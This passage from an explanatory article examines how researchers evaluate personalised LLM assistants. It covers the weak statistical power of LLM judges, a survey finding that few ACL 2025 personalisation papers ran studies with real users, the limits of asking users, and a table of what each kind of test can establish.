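The judges may still have learned something about the users. With two liked outputs for every rejected one, a program that always answers "satisfied" is right about 67% of the time. A judge that spotted 60% of the rejected outputs and recognised 65% of the liked ones would be right only 63% of the time, yet it would tell the two apart better than a coin toss and could help a developer decide which outputs to check first. The test sets were also small, some with only slightly more than 50 examples. On a set of 60, a judge would need 47 correct answers, or 78%, to beat the simple program at the usual level of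 significance, and even more after the researchers' correction for multiple tests, so a moderately useful judge could easily have failed.

### How unusual is a study with real users?

Balepur and colleagues surveyed how researchers test personalisation in papers from the 2025 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), one of the main conferences on language technology. They found 43 papers with "personalization" or "personalized" in the title and kept the 31 that proposed a new method or evaluation. Only two of these included a study with real end users. One study had eight participants, and the other collected satisfaction ratings from 1,233 users of a tool that recommends scientific papers.

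In the survey's detailed count, 14 of the 31 papers relied mainly on synthetic data and 18 used LLM judges. Ten of those 18 had checked whether the judge was reliable. The survey's introduction gives 18 papers for synthetic data and 17 for judges, so these two figures are best treated as approximate. One person classified the papers, and a search by title will have missed some relevant work. Still, the conclusion that user studies are rare would change only if the search had missed a great many of them.

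### The limits of asking users

Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one system online, MyScholarQA, so the errors they found may be partly specific to it. They also don't claim that their list of errors is complete. A different prompt, or a judge trained on more user feedback, might predict satisfaction better.

They also warn that people's choices reflect their expectations. One participant avoided complex actions until he had seen the system handle the basics, so his choices didn't fully show what he wanted. Participants also had to guess how useful a report would be, since they hadn't yet used it in their work. The authors suggest longer studies that allow for learning, and measures such as the time a task takes and the citations a user opens.

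Another weakness of the profiles as evidence about preferences is that participants could choose papers they admired or needed for a project, as well as papers they had written. A claim about a participant's writing style may therefore describe someone else's writing, and the participant may approve of it because it describes how they want to write.

People can also be satisfied with an inaccurate profile. They readily accept vague statements as accurate descriptions of themselves, which psychologists call the Barnum effect. Participants in this study noticed some generic claims, but they may have missed others. To measure this, an experimenter could mix in claims from a comparable researcher's profile, much as ENOUGH replaces a user's records with matched ones. If participants accepted those claims nearly as often as claims from their own profiles, their approval would be weak evidence that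 a profile was personal.

### What each kind of test can establish

No single test answers the question in this section's title, because each one holds something different fixed:

| Test | What it can establish |
|---|---|
| Assistants with subsets of the true preferences | Whether a score falls when preferences are missing |
| Synthetic users | Whether a method can recover preferences that a user shows consistently, and which of two methods does so better |
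| People judging texts by an assigned preference | Whether human readers agree with the LLM judge |
| A judge comparing a profile with the user's past work | Whether the work contradicts the profile |
| Users judging their own profile | Whether they recognise themselves in it and want the assistant to act on it |
| Users' own work over several months | Whether the profile saves them effort |

Offline tests are good at ruling methods out. A method that can't infer a synthetic user's taste for rhyming screenplays is unlikely to detect that a real person puts the most serious fault first. Offline tests also let a developer compare dozens of versions before involving real users. Balepur and colleagues recommend using them this way, as necessary but insufficient checks.

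A convincing test for the researcher with the blunt emails would use reviews she has to write anyway. For each one, the assistant would write a draft from either a description of her preferences or a description of those of another academic who reviews similar papers, chosen at random and without telling her which. The experimenter would record how long she spent on each draft before sending it. Occasionally she would write a review without seeing a draft, to check that her habits hadn't drifted towards the assistant's. If her own description saved her no more time than the other academic's, it would have failed the test, even if it looked accurate to her or to a judge.
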